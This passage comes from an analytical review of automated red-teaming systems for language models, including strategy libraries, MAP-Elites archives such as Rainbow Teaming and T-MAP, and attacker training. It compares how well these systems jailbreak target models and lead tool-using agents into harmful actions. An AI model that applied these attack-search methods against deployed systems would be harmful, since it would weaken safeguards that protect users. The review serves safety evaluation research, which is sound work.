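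The differences between versions are also less certain than they would normally be in a test on 400 goals, because the results for different goals are not independent. A good strategy found early can help on hundreds of later goals, so one lucky discovery could raise the score of a whole run, and the paper gives only one figure for each version and target.

Judge mistakes last longer in a system like this because when the judge wrongly scores a reply as a success, the strategy goes into the successful store and may be retrieved for similar goals. On Claude-3.7-Sonnet, ASTRA succeeded on 36 percent of goals, which implies about 3,000 failed attempts and 144 successes. If the judge wrongly passed 1 percent of the failures, about 30 of those 144 successes would be false.

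To check whether the strategies work on new goals, Liu and colleagues froze a library built on HarmBench and used it on 50 goals from AdvBench. Success rates were similar to those on HarmBench for most targets, including 88 percent on GPT-4o and 42 percent on Claude-3.7-Sonnet. They did not report the attacker's success rate on those 50 goals without the library, so the result shows that the system still works on them but not how much the stored strategies helped.

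They also gave a fixed library to other attackers. With Gemini-2-Flash as the attacker, the success rate against Gemini-2.5-Flash was 60 percent, the same as ASTRA's usual attacker achieved without any strategies. A library's value therefore depends partly on the model using it, and a size that suits one attacker may not suit another.

### Libraries that test new strategies before adding them

AutoRedTeamer, built by Zhou and colleagues, looks up similar past cases and the attacks that worked on them, and a language model then chooses an attack. Its library started with four human-designed attacks, and its agent added eight more, some from published papers and some of its own invention. The researchers compared three versions of the library on Llama-3.1-70B.

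| Library | Number of attacks | Goals broken |
|---|---|---|
| Human-designed attacks only | 4 | 75% |
| Agent-added attacks only | 8 | 78% |
| Both | 12 | 82% |

The largest library did best, which is direct evidence that growth can help. The paper gives two figures for the full library, 82 percent in its table and 86 percent in its text. The lower figure is more likely to be right, since it matches the main results, but it makes the evidence weaker. If the comparison used all 240 of the study's HarmBench goals, an unpaired test of 82 against 75 percent gives a p-value of about 0.06, and 82 against 78 gives about 0.25. With 86 percent, the p-values would be about 0.003 and 0.02.

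The gain is also smaller than it could have been. If the two sets of attacks had failed independently of each other, and each had kept its full budget, together they would have broken about 95 percent of the goals. Either they mostly broke the same goals or the search did not have enough attempts to use both sets fully. The three libraries also contain different attacks, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the number of attacks from the effect of their quality.

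AutoRedTeamer requires a new attack to succeed 30 percent of the time, which is a low threshold, and the system may not have measured success rates precisely. Adding the eight attacks took 82 model calls, or about ten each. With ten trials, an attack with a true success rate of 15 percent would pass about 18 percent of the time, and one with a true rate of 40 percent would fail about 17 percent of the time. Accepting a weak attack does limited harm because the system can stop choosing it.

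*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a much stricter test. Its pool grew from 50 strategies to 200. Candidates came from public sources and from combining or altering strategies already in the pool. The system dropped any candidate that was too similar to an existing strategy (the cosine similarity threshold was 0.80). It then tried the rest on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, and kept only those that succeeded at least 80 percent of the time. The goals for this test came from a different benchmark than those in the final evaluation.

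With 200 strategies and up to 60 queries per goal, DARWIN broke 78.2 percent of HarmBench goals on Claude Sonnet 4.6. A comparison system called Fixed, which picked at random from 200 strategies found by external search, broke 25.2 percent. Both pools were the same size, so the number of strategies cannot explain the 53-point gap. The gap could come from better strategies, better selection or DARWIN's refinement of failed attacks.

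In another experiment, Qi and colleagues removed DARWIN's method of choosing the next strategy, and success on Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell to 65.0 percent. Selection therefore seems to account for about 13 of the 53 points, and the strategies and refinements for most of the rest. Selection had a larger effect on speed. Without it, the average number of queries rose from 18.4 to 39.0 on GPT-5.5 and from 2.4 to 13.2 on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

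DARWIN chooses strategies using a table of preferences for which strategy should follow which, rather than by their similarity to the goal. It updates the table after each attempt. A pool of 50 strategies has 2,500 ordered pairs and a pool of 200 has 40,000, so a larger pool makes the table much harder to fill. If the test on Claude Sonnet 4.6 used HarmBench's 400 text goals, as the percentages suggest, DARWIN made about 11,300 queries, of which only about 7,500 tried one strategy after another, so it never tried at least four-fifths of the pairs.

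The updating rule partly makes up for this. In a pool of 200, each pair starts with a 0.5 percent chance of selection. One success raises that to about 9.5 percent, while one failure early in the run lowers it only slightly. The program can concentrate on a few successful pairs long before it has tried the others. The rule also gives the same boost to a pair that succeeded by luck.

Some evidence suggests that DARWIN improved as its pool grew. The researchers saved the attacker at seven sizes between 50 and 200 strategies and ran each version against saved versions of a filter trained alongside it. Attackers with larger pools did better against the early filters, and the one with 150 strategies got past the earliest filter on 84 percent of goals. But the attackers with larger pools had also received more feedback from the filters, so pool size may not be the only reason they did better.

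The admission test sets a minimum standard of quality as the pool grows, which should prevent most dilution. But it uses one small model, so it may admit strategies that are useless against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and reject some of the few that work.

### Discarding strategies as well as adding them

*Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier systems, including AutoDAN-Turbo, let their libraries grow without enough management, so that redundant and outdated strategies crowd out reliable ones. The paper's system, MemoAttack, limits the size of its library. New strategies start on probation and become fully active only if they do well. The system retires strategies that decline, occasionally tries them again, and eventually deletes the ones that keep failing. It merges a new strategy with an active one if their cosine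 similarity is at least 0.92, so that their results count towards one record.

MemoAttack can reuse a strategy, alter one or invent one. It chooses between existing strategies by Thompson sampling, using separate records of how often each strategy improved an attempt and how often it completed an attack. The first record keeps MemoAttack from neglecting strategies that make progress without finishing an attack, like operator A in the earlier two-step example. MemoAttack also considers how well a strategy matches the goal and penalises strategies it has used too often.

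The researchers removed one part of the system at a time and tested each version on 150 AdvBench goals against Qwen3.5, with up to 80 attempts per goal.

| Version | Goals broken | Average attempts per goal |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93.3% | 16.6 |
| No new strategies | 86.0% | 28.0 |
| No probation, retirement or deletion | 82.0% | 31.8 |
| Strategies chosen at random | 78.7% | 37.5 |
| No stored strategies | 72.0% | 40.7 |

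A library that could add and discard strategies did better than one that could only reuse its initial strategies. But when the library could add strategies without managing them, attacks succeeded on 82 percent of goals, compared with 86 percent for the library that could not grow. That difference is only six goals and could easily be chance. Still, adding strategies seems to have helped only when the system also controlled which ones it kept using.

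Of these red-teaming experiments, this one comes closest to showing that an overgrown library does harm. The version without management scored 11 points lower than the full system, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. It probably had more weak strategies competing for selection, but it also lacked the trial period for new strategies and the ability to bring old ones back. Zhang and colleagues did not vary the limit on the library's size, so the best limit is unknown.

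Random selection lost most of the benefit of having a library. Informed selection succeeded on 140 goals, random selection on 118, and the version with no stored strategies on 108. The gap between the last two could be due to chance.

Over a longer run of 400 goals, the average number of attempts fell from 19.7 for the first 50 goals to 10.9 for the last 50. The system improved with experience, but a larger library was not necessarily the cause. The library stopped growing when it reached its limit, while the records of which strategies worked kept improving. The order of the goals could also have contributed, since the figures come from one sequence.

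### Experiments outside red-teaming

Systems for other tasks use the same method, and one team varied the size of its library. In *Thinking Before You Speak*, Liu, Chai and colleagues (2025) built a library of short notes to help a small language model solve mathematics problems. Each note describes a situation in the middle of a solution and a goal for the next step. Before each step, the model drafts a note, retrieves the eight stored notes with the most similar situations, and uses them as examples to improve the draft.

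The researchers ranked the notes by how well they worked and built libraries of different sizes from the best ones. Accuracy was highest with 50 notes on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and with 500 notes on problems from the AIME, a harder competition. Their explanation is that a smaller library leaves out poor notes, but one that is too small covers too few types of problem.

The full library must have held between 500 and 1,500 notes, because the researchers divided each of 500 worked solutions into one to three steps and wrote a note for each step. This library was still useful, but keeping only the best notes raised accuracy slightly, from 58.9 to 61.2 percent on MATH-500 and from 19.5 to 21.9 percent on the AIME problems, averaged over eight runs.

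The model always retrieved eight notes, so the decline must have come from which notes it retrieved rather than how many it had to read. But the researchers removed the worst notes first, so the larger libraries also had lower average quality, the same problem as in the ContextualJailbreak experiment. A random set of 50 notes might have done worse than the full library.

The result also depends on how they ranked the notes. They multiplied each note's share of correct answers by the logarithm of the number of times the system had used it. A note used once scores zero even if it led to the right answer, and a note that was right 40 times out of 100 ranks above one that was right 6 times out of 10. Small libraries therefore contain notes of general use, and specialised ones are dropped early. This may explain why the harder AIME problems needed a larger library.

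More seriously, the ranking used the correct answers to the test questions. The system tried the notes on those questions, counted the correct answers each note led to, and was then tested on the same questions. As with the ContextualJailbreak ranking, this overlap favours small libraries, so the best size on new questions would probably be larger.

*Can a Small Model Learn to Look Before It Leaps?* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) supports the idea that stored failures can be useful. It describes LEAP, a system that checks whether a language model's answers are true. When a check fails, LEAP writes down what went wrong and how to avoid it, and it retrieves the two most relevant notes when planning a new check. The process produced 1,889 different strategies for checking answers. Without the notes, accuracy fell from 69.8 to 55.6 percent on one benchmark and from 74.2 to 70.0 percent on another.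 Unlike in ASTRA, the notes come only from failures, so the drop in accuracy measures the value of retrieving them at all.

### What carries over to red-teaming

None of the comparisons changes the number of strategies while keeping everything else the same.

| Experiment | What the researchers changed | What else changed | Strategies read or used at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASTRA, number retrieved | Strategies given to the attacker | Nothing obvious | 0 to 15 |
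| ASTRA, stores removed | Types of strategy available | Number retrieved | Probably 6, down from 9 |
| AutoRedTeamer | 4, 8 or 12 attacks | Which attacks were available | One |
| DARWIN and Fixed | Source of 200 strategies | Selection and refinement | One, added to earlier ones |
| MemoAttack, management removed | Whether weak strategies left the pool | Trial periods and second chances | A short list |
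| Mathematics notes | Number of notes | Average quality | Always 8 |

The mathematics experiment is the only one that varied the size of a library over a range while keeping the number of entries retrieved constant. Its general lesson probably applies to red-teaming, because any retrieval system can miss a good entry when a worse one is more similar to the query. The best library size was 50 on one mathematics test and 500 on another with the same language model, so these figures are of little use for choosing the size of an attack library.

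Poor retrieval should also do less harm in red-teaming than in mathematics. The mathematics system had one chance at each question, while ASTRA had ten attempts at each goal and MemoAttack had 80. If the first strategies fail, the attacker can try others, so a crowded store may slow the search without reducing the number of goals the attacker achieves. The harm should be greatest when the attacker has few attempts and the target is difficult, as it is when a search chooses operators at random.

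Unlike mathematical methods, attack strategies go out of date as targets and defences change. MemoAttack's retirement system is a sensible response because it stops using a strategy that has become less effective but can bring it back if the target changes again.

A direct test could adapt the random-draw design suggested earlier for operators. A tester would build a store on half of the HarmBench goals, freeze it, and draw random subsets of 25, 50, 100 and 200 strategies. The attacker would always read nine strategies picked by similarity search, and the tester would measure success on the other half of the goals. Repeating the test at each size with nine randomly chosen strategies would show how much the similarity search helps. If random choice did as well, a tester could stop using similarity and choose strategies by their past results.

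A second version could add near-duplicates or failed strategies without labels, to measure the harm from each separately. It would help if the attacker named the strategies it uses, as MemoAttack does, because a retrieved strategy that the attacker doesn't use only adds to the text it has to process. The tester should also repeat the experiment with several independently built stores, since the strategies a system happens to find early can affect those it finds later.

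## Quality-diversity archives and the cost of more categories

A search that keeps the best attack in each category of an archive usually finds more varied attacks. But every extra category leaves fewer attempts for the others, and a tester can easily mistake a full archive for a thorough test.

### How MAP-Elites works

Most of these archives use MAP-Elites, an algorithm that Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, tested on neural networks and soft robots. The tester first chooses descriptors, which are the properties in which the results should differ, and divides each one into bands or categories. A robot's descriptors might be its height and weight, and an attack's might be the type of harm and the style of attack. Each combination is a cell. Applied to attacks, the search works like this:

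1. Generate some random attacks and put each one in the cell that matches its descriptors. If several belong in the same cell, keep the best.
2. Pick a filled cell at random and copy its attack.
3. Alter the copy.
4. Send the new attack to the target, have the judge score the reply, and work out which cell the attack belongs in.
5. Store the attack if that cell is empty or if it scores higher than the current occupant. Otherwise discard it.
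6. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

An ordinary evolutionary search compares every attack with every other. Once one attack does well, its descendants crowd out the rest, and the search uses its remaining attempts on variations of a single idea. In MAP-Elites, an attack competes only with the occupant of its own cell, so a successful role-play attack can't displace a mediocre attack in another style. Each occupant is also equally likely to be chosen as a parent, however well it scores, so with 50 filled cells each one is the starting point for 2 percent of new attacks.

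Keeping mediocre solutions can also help a search find good ones. In Mouret and Clune's neural network test, with 20 runs of each method, MAP-Elites found better networks than an evolutionary search that optimized only for performance. They traced the ancestry of four stored networks and found that the lineages had passed through many regions of the grid, along routes that a search concentrated on one region would have missed.

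Some cells may stay empty however long the search runs, because no robot can have that combination of height and weight. Mouret and Clune also point out that MAP-Elites is unnecessary if the tester can move directly to any cell, since the tester could then search every cell in turn. This matters in red-teaming, where software can often specify which category and style the attacker should use.

### Rainbow Teaming

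*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applies MAP-Elites to red-teaming. Its main archive has 100 cells, one for each combination of ten risk categories and ten attack styles. The program first picks a cell, favouring those whose attacks score poorly, then has the attacker rewrite a stored attack to fit it. The judge compares the replies to the new attack and to the one already in the cell, and the program keeps whichever attack drew the more harmful reply.

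After 2,000 iterations, about 92 percent of the stored attacks succeeded against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98 percent against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. A version that wrote every attack from scratch and one that altered attacks only within their own cells both did worse, so moving attacks between categories helped.

The grid doesn't guarantee variety, because nearly identical attacks can fill many cells. Samvelyan and colleagues therefore discard any new attack whose wording is too close to that of the attack it was derived from, which removes about 24 percent of new attacks. Without this filter, the share of stored attacks that succeeded rose from 92 to 99 percent, but a measure of overlap in their wording rose from 0.42 to 0.79. A tester who looked only at the success rate and filled cells would have preferred the more repetitive archive.

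The success rate also depends heavily on the judge. The researchers generated 1,000 attacks for the 100 goals in JailbreakBench and counted an attack as successful if any of four replies was harmful. The benchmark's classifier found successes on 7 goals, while Llama Guard found them on 41. PAIR, with the same attacker model, succeeded on 1 goal according to the classifier and 11 according to Llama Guard. In a cybersecurity test, the automatic judge passed every stored attack on all four targets, but human experts passed only 80 to 94 percent.

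### Adding operators and adding categories

A new operator gives the search another way to move around the grid, while a new category adds cells to fill. A useless operator takes attempts from useful ones for as long as the search keeps choosing it. A new category also takes attempts from the old ones, but it makes room for results that the smaller archive couldn't hold, so the share of cells filled isn't a fair comparison between the two archives.

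*DEI* (Donaghy and Rastogi, 2026) changed the operators while keeping the grid fixed. Language models acted as the operators by rewriting stored programs for Core War, a game in which small programs try to crash one another inside a simulated computer. With about the same total number of model calls, a single model filled 63.0 percent of the cells, four copies of one model filled 59.0 percent, and four different models filled 80.6 percent. The extra models helped because they produced different programs. This is what complementarity between operators would predict, although the test did not involve red-teaming.

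Each added descriptor multiplies the number of cells, so covering the archive takes more attempts. With ten categories per descriptor, two descriptors make 100 cells, three make 1,000 and four make 10,000. A run of 2,000 attempts would average 20 per cell with two descriptors, two per cell with three, and one for every five cells with four.

Mouret and Clune suggest choosing the size of the cells to suit the available computing power, or starting with large cells and dividing them as the search proceeds. The tester can also fix the number of cells in advance. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, note that MAP-Elites can use a Voronoi partition instead of a grid. The tester spreads a chosen number of points through the space of descriptors, and each solution goes in the cell of its nearest point. Adding a descriptor then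 makes each cell broader without adding more cells. This works for descriptors with a natural distance, such as length, but there is no obvious distance between role play and misspelling.

### A grid of 216 cells

Mitra (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, combined six strategies, six ways of encoding the text and six bands of prompt length into 216 cells. For three of the four targets, the search ran for 30 generations of 30 attempts, or 900 attempts. That is an average of about four attempts per cell. Without prompt length, the average would have been 25.

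Suppose the attempts were spread evenly and each had a 5 percent chance of success. The two grids would then give very different descriptions of the same search:

| | Without length | With length |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | 36 | 216 |
| Attempts per cell | 25 | about 4 |
| Share of cells with a success | 72% | 19% |
| Number of cells with a success | 26 | 42 |

Adding length as a category raises the number of successful cells and lowers the percentage, even though the attacks are the same. The search actually gets worse because each cell gets fewer attempts to improve on its current attack. With 25 attempts, a promising attack can be improved several times, whereas four attempts barely allow one round of improvement.

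Mitra's search filled 36 of the 216 cells, or 16.7 percent, and the number levelled off around generation 20. The program stores any attack that reaches an empty cell, even if the target refuses it, so 900 attempts landing in random cells would have filled about 213. A shortage of attempts therefore can't be the main reason for the low coverage. The program builds its attacks from templates around one fixed placeholder request, so the strategy and encoding probably determine most of the length, and many of the 216 combinations may have been impossible to produce.

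It is not clear whether length added any coverage. The search filled 36 cells, and there are 36 pairs of strategy and encoding, so length added nothing if the search found each pair at only one length. But Mitra reports only that the search found more than ten pairs per target. If it found only slightly more than ten, it would have needed about three lengths for each pair to fill 36 cells. Counting the different pairs among the filled cells would show whether length added any. Even if it did, Mitra reports no success rates by length, so there is no evidence that the added cells represent different weaknesses.

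A tester could have tried each of the 36 pairs directly 25 times, and Mouret and Clune consider MAP-Elites unnecessary in such cases. The algorithm would be more useful if good attacks on one pair led to good attacks on another.

The scores were too coarse to guide the search well. The judge looked for standard refusal phrases and gave 0 for a refusal, 0.4 for an ambiguous reply and 1 for compliance. The paper also lists scores of 0.8 without defining them. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best score was 0.4 for all six strategies. A new attack must score higher than the one already in its cell to replace it, so the first attack to score 0.4 in a cell stayed there for the rest of the run. Mitra concludes that Claude's ambiguous replies gave the search no improvement in score to follow, and doesn't claim that the model would resist a larger search. The judge may also have given the same score to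 replies that differed in meaningful ways.

Mitra checked 50 replies by hand and estimated that the judge misclassified about 12 percent, mostly ambiguous replies that it marked as refusals. Because the sample was small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 24 percent.

### Lucky attacks that hold a cell

A target may refuse an attack nine times and comply on the tenth. If the search tries each attack only once, a weak attack that happens to succeed can occupy an archive cell and remain there.

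Suppose that one new attack in ten works 60 percent of the time, the other nine work 5 percent of the time, and the judge scores success as 1 and failure as 0. Out of 1,000 new attacks, the 100 strong ones produce 60 successes and the 900 weak ones produce 45. No later attack can score above 1, so the first success in each cell is permanent. About 43 percent of the filled cells would therefore hold a weak attack. Every stored attack would have a score of 1, but if the tester ran them all again, only about 36 percent would succeed. About 43 percent of new attacks would also start from a weak one.

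Repeated trials reduce the problem. If the search tried every new attack three times and required at least two successes, weak attacks would occupy about 9 percent of the filled cells. But this triples the queries needed per attack, so the 900 queries in Mitra's test would cover only 300 attacks, or 1.4 per cell.

Repeating only the successful attacks takes far fewer queries. The search could try each attack once, retry it twice if it succeeds, and keep it only if at least one retry also succeeds. Weak attacks would then hold about 8 percent of the filled cells, and the number of queries would rise by only 21 percent. However, the search would also reject about one in six strong attacks that had succeeded on the first try.

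Samvelyan and colleagues repeat each of the judge's comparisons, swap the order of the replies and take a majority vote. This reduces the judge's random errors, but every vote still relies on the same single reply to the new attack, which may have been a fluke. Repetition also doesn't correct a judge that consistently misjudges one kind of reply, and these errors build up as the search continues.

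*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (QDRT; Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) keeps several attacks in each cell while training its attackers, so one attack that scored well by luck can't exclude all the others. When a cell is full, QDRT removes the attack with the lowest recorded score. Lucky attacks therefore tend to stay, but they share the cell with others that may be better.

### Sharing attacks between cells

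A search can do well with only a few attempts per cell if attacks from one cell help in others. *T-MAP* (2026) describes a system for testing AI agents that use tools such as email, a web browser or a file system. Its archive crosses eight types of risk with eight attack styles. The search made 300 attempts in each of five environments, or about five per cell, almost as few as in Mitra's test. An attack counted as realised only if the agent completed the harmful action.

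Several methods made the same number of attempts against GPT-5-mini. A method that refined each cell's attack using only that cell's own results ended with realised attacks in 15.6 percent of cells. One that adapted successful attacks from other cells, following Rainbow Teaming, reached 32.5 percent. T-MAP, which also adapts attacks from other cells, reached 57.8 percent. It first uses a language model to analyse why the original attack worked and why the destination cell's current attack failed. T-MAP also records which tool calls tend to succeed after which others. Without that record, its success rate fell by about 13 percentage points in a separate test.

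T-MAP found an average of 21.8 different tool-call sequences that led to a realised attack, compared with 12.8 for the method based on Rainbow Teaming. This is direct evidence that a search can become more successful and more varied at the same time.

The paper warns that archive coverage is "not a definitive measure of true diversity", because an attacker could fill many cells by applying different styles to the same sequence of tool calls. Its results suggest this happened to some extent. The 57.8 percent success rate corresponds to about 37 cells, but the whole search found only about 22 successful sequences, so at least 15 cells must have repeated a sequence from another cell. Some of these repeats may still be useful, since the same tools can cause different kinds of harm.

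### Grouping attacks without a fixed grid

A tester can avoid choosing categories in advance by letting the program group similar attacks during the search, a technique called speciation. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, tested two measures of similarity and two ways of forming groups. One measure compares the meanings of two prompts, and the other estimates whether the prompts logically imply each other. The leader method adds an attack to a group if it is similar enough to the group's best member. The density method links neighbouring attacks into chains, so attacks at opposite ends of a group may have little in common.

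Depending on these choices, Shelar and Desell sorted the same 3,139 prompts into anywhere from 10 to 463 groups, even with the same similarity threshold. In the version with ten groups, about 81 percent of the grouped prompts were in a group dominated by another topic. The number of groups is therefore a poor measure of how many kinds of attack the search has found.

They then ran each combination ten times, with 2,000 evaluations per run, and also tested a search with no groups. The score is a moderation model's 0-to-1 rating of the reply, reduced if the reply is a refusal.

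| Similarity measure | Grouping method | Median number of groups | Median score of the top 50 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Leader | 89 | 0.69 |
| Meaning | Density | 55 | 0.80 |
| Implication | Leader | 60.5 | 0.63 |
| Implication | Density | 2 | 0.80 |
| None | None | n/a | 0.60 |

The version with a median of two groups scored as well as the one with 55. The density method had higher medians than the leader method, but the 95 percent intervals for the differences include zero, so the differences could be due to chance. The top 50 attacks became more alike during the search in every version, and neither grouping method consistently slowed this.

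The two best-scoring versions had the same median score but found very different attacks. With the meaning measure, the density method produced 21 groups whose best attack scored above 0.9, covering 20 topics. With the implication measure, it left 70 attacks with such scores outside any group, but these covered only seven topics, and 34 came from one starting prompt. A tester who wants to find different failures should therefore prefer the meaning measure.

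### When training narrows the attacker

Some systems train the attacker on its own results, which can reduce the variety of its attacks even if the available strategies stay the same. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, followed three training runs in which an attacker with 14 billion parameters and a smaller defending model took turns learning. The attacker's reward depended only on success. After each of its 24 updates, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 goals, and Tava measured how much the attacks for the same goal differed in meaning.

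By the end, the three attackers retained 63, 61 and 63 percent of their original spread, although in two runs it first rose to 141 and 166 percent. Part of the later fall may reflect longer attacks, which tend to score as more similar on this measure. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the attackers retained 71, 68 and 72 percent. Tava decided to stop training after seeing that the spread had fallen, which makes the final figures somewhat less reliable.

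The narrower attackers were far more successful. Against an untrained version of the defender, the share of goals broken at the first attempt rose from 4 percent or less to between 58 and 85 percent. All three attackers broke every goal within eight attempts. The loss of variety therefore did not reduce the number of goals broken in this test. It would matter more for a developer who wants to know how many different strategies work, or for a defender trained only on the attacks it encounters.

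Tava had no comparison group, so the experiment can't show whether a different reward would have kept the attacks varied. Wang and colleagues' experiments with QDRT provide some evidence that it would. Their archive has 154 cells, one for each combination of 14 risk categories and 11 attack styles. During training, the program gives each attacker a category and a style, and the reward is highest when the attack succeeds and the judges recognise both. The table shows the share of cells filled.

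| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker before reward training | 60% | 69% | 73% |
| Trained for success only | 58% | 58% | 68% |
| Trained for success and varied wording | 74% | 75% | 80% |
| QDRT | 96% | 98% | 98% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 40% | 66% | 46% |

Training for success alone slightly reduced coverage on all three targets, while both methods that encouraged variety increased it. The QDRT attackers gained coverage without giving up quality. Dividing the total harmfulness score by the number of filled cells gives averages of 0.69, 0.62 and 0.86 on the three targets, compared with 0.70, 0.67 and 0.82 for the attackers trained for varied wording. QDRT's averages include many cells that the other attackers never filled, which are probably harder.

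The comparison with Rainbow Teaming is less fair. Rainbow Teaming started from ordinary benchmark prompts, while the QDRT attackers had first trained on a larger set of improved attacks. Even before reward training, those attackers covered more cells than Rainbow Teaming did. The two papers also scored attacks differently. Samvelyan and colleagues put each attack in the cell the attacker was aiming for, while Wang and colleagues had judges decide which category and style it matched. Only the first rule lets an attacker fill the grid while ignoring its instructions.

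A judge that helps define the reward may also score the attackers trained on that reward too highly. To check this, Wang and colleagues had a model not used in training relabel the attack styles. QDRT's total scores fell by 2 to 10 percent, but it still ranked first on every target. They did not test a different set of categories, so the experiment can't show whether 154 cells is too many or too few.

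### What a full archive shows about safety

A developer who uses an archive as evidence that a model is safe cannot assume that covering 96 percent of the cells, and fixing every weakness found, leaves only 4 percent of the original danger. Shihab and Afrin (2026) show this in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*. They studied models that score the steps in a mathematical solution, and looked for edits that make a correct solution wrong but raise its score. Their argument about coverage applies to any archive.

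Suppose a share ρ of the cells have been repaired, attacks in those cells now have a severity of at most ε, and attacks in the other cells have a severity of at most *U*. The worst severity in each cell, averaged over all cells, is then at most ρε + (1 − ρ)*U*. With 96 percent of cells repaired, ε = 0.02 and *U* = 1, this average is at most 0.06. But the worst attack can still have a severity of 1, because the most dangerous cell may be among the 4 percent that the search missed.

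Shihab and Afrin illustrated this with a simulated grid of 576 cells, in which the worst attack initially had a severity of 1. The worst remaining severity stayed at 0.95 as coverage rose from 55 to 82 percent, and was still 0.62 at 96 percent. It fell to 0.15 only when a single cell was left uncovered.

To put an upper limit on worst-case severity, a tester needs to know how far any possible attack could be from those already checked. If severity changes by at most *L* for each unit of distance between attacks, and every possible attack is within a distance *r* of a checked one, then the worst severity is at most ε + *Lr*. Nobody has a reliable value for either *L* or *r* for attacks written in ordinary language. A small change in wording can turn a refusal into compliance, so *L* may be very large.

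The calculation also assumes that every attack in a repaired cell is now harmless. An archive normally stores one attack from each cell, and fixing that attack may leave many others in the cell still working. Shihab and Afrin therefore recommend reporting separately which cells the search visited, where it found a failure, and where there is proof that the weakness is gone. A cell with no recorded failure may be safe, or the search may have made too few attempts there.

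In tests on a real scoring model, with 25 cells and 45 evaluations per problem, MAP-Elites found failures in 40 percent of the cells. Random search and a systematic search of the grid each found them in 48 percent, while a search for the single worst failure found them in 12 percent. Keeping some variety helped, but MAP-Elites had no advantage over the simpler random and systematic searches on such a small grid. Its attacks were also no better for repairing the model. After training on the MAP-Elites archive, the model still failed on two to four of 54 test problems, compared with two after training on attacks from random or systematic search.

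Samvelyan and colleagues also trained Llama 2-chat 7B on attacks from 12 archives and tested it on 300 attacks from three others. Training reduced the share that succeeded from 92 to 0.3 percent, and it reduced PAIR's success rate from 14 percent to zero. But when they ran Rainbow Teaming again on the trained model, 39 percent of the attacks in the new archive succeeded.

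## Evidence from evolutionary computation and software testing

Researchers in optimisation and software testing also decide how many operators to give a search, and they can usually run far more trials than a red-teamer. In most of their results, a larger set of operators helps a search that learns which ones to use. The clearest evidence that extra operators hurt comes from searches that choose operators at random.

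### How a search learns which operators to use

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions and uses operators to alter or combine them. *Adaptive operator selection* changes how often the algorithm uses each operator during a run. *Unified Framework for the Adaptive Operator Selection of Discrete Parameters* (Sharma, López-Ibáñez and Kazakov, 2020) describes its two parts, credit assignment and operator selection. Credit assignment rewards an operator for the solutions it produced, most often based on how much each improved on its parent. Operator selection then uses these rewards to set the probability of choosing each operator.

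The program keeps a running estimate of each operator's usefulness, *u*. A common rule replaces *u* with (1 − α)*u* + α*r*, where *r* is the latest reward and α sets how quickly the program forgets older results. Goëffon, Lardeux and Saubion (2014), in *Simulating Non Stationary Operators in Search Algorithms*, give the classic formula for the next step, called probability matching. With *K* operators, the chance of using operator *i* is

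*p*ᵢ = *p*min + (1 − *K* × *p*min) × *u*ᵢ / (*u*₁ + … + *u*ₖ)

The minimum probability, *p*min, keeps the program trying every operator occasionally, in case a poor one becomes useful later. But the minimums for all *K* operators together take up a share *K* × *p*min of attempts, so only the remainder depends on results. The table shows the effect of a minimum of 2 percent.

| Operators | Attempts that the minimums take up | Largest possible share for the best operator |
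|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 92% |
| 10 | 20% | 82% |
| 20 | 40% | 62% |
| 30 | 60% | 42% |
| 50 | 100% | 2% |

With 50 operators, the program chooses at random. A tester can avoid this by lowering each operator's minimum share of attempts as the library grows, but the program then tries each weak operator less often. If the minimums for 50 operators add up to 20 percent of attempts, an operator at the minimum has only a one-in-three chance of being tried at all in 100 attempts.

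Probability matching also gives mediocre operators too many attempts, because it uses each operator in proportion to its success rate. Suppose one operator succeeds 10 percent of the time and nine others succeed 5 percent of the time. Even with perfect knowledge of these rates, probability matching that guarantees each operator at least 2 percent of the attempts gives the best one only about 17 percent. The overall success rate is 5.8 percent, barely above the 5.5 percent from choosing at random.

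Adaptive pursuit, which Goëffon and colleagues also describe, raises the share of uses given to the operator with the best estimate towards the largest the minimums allow. In the same example, it would succeed 9.1 percent of the time with nine mediocre operators and 7.1 percent with 29. Probability matching would succeed 5.2 percent of the time with 29. Even a search that has identified the best operator therefore succeeds less often with a larger library if the minimum share for each operator stays the same.

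### Why an operator's value changes

A learner also has to keep up with changes in which operator works best during the search. According to Sharma and colleagues, some operators are good at exploring new areas and others at refining the best solution so far, and no single one is best at every stage. *An adaptive large neighborhood search heuristic* (2023) reports that a program for scheduling ships into berths at several ports used one of its operators only at the beginning of a one-hour run.

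An operator can also become less useful with use, because it soon finds the improvements it can make. In a model by Goëffon and colleagues, an operator used in a share *q* of recent steps earns 1 − *q* of its full reward the next time it is used. Some operators in the model never earn any reward.

If the program picks at random among *N* operators, of which *M* are useful, the average reward per step is (*M*/*N*)(1 − 1/*N*). With two operators, both useful, the average is 0.5. Adding two useless ones halves the share of steps that go to useful operators, but the average falls only to 0.375 because each useful operator has more time to recover. If all four operators are useful, the average is 0.75. Variety therefore helps more when operators wear out, and dilution does less harm.

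The researchers then compared selection policies with eight operators. In the version where an operator scored nothing if the program used it twice in a row, the highest possible score was 1,000 when at least two operators were useful. With three useful operators, random choice scored 357, probability matching 594 and UCB 909, averaged over each policy's best runs. A greedy policy scored 1 because it kept repeating the operator that had worked first. With only one useful operator, UCB scored 86 and random choice 130, so a good learning rule can do worse than chance when the best choice depends on which operator the program has just used.

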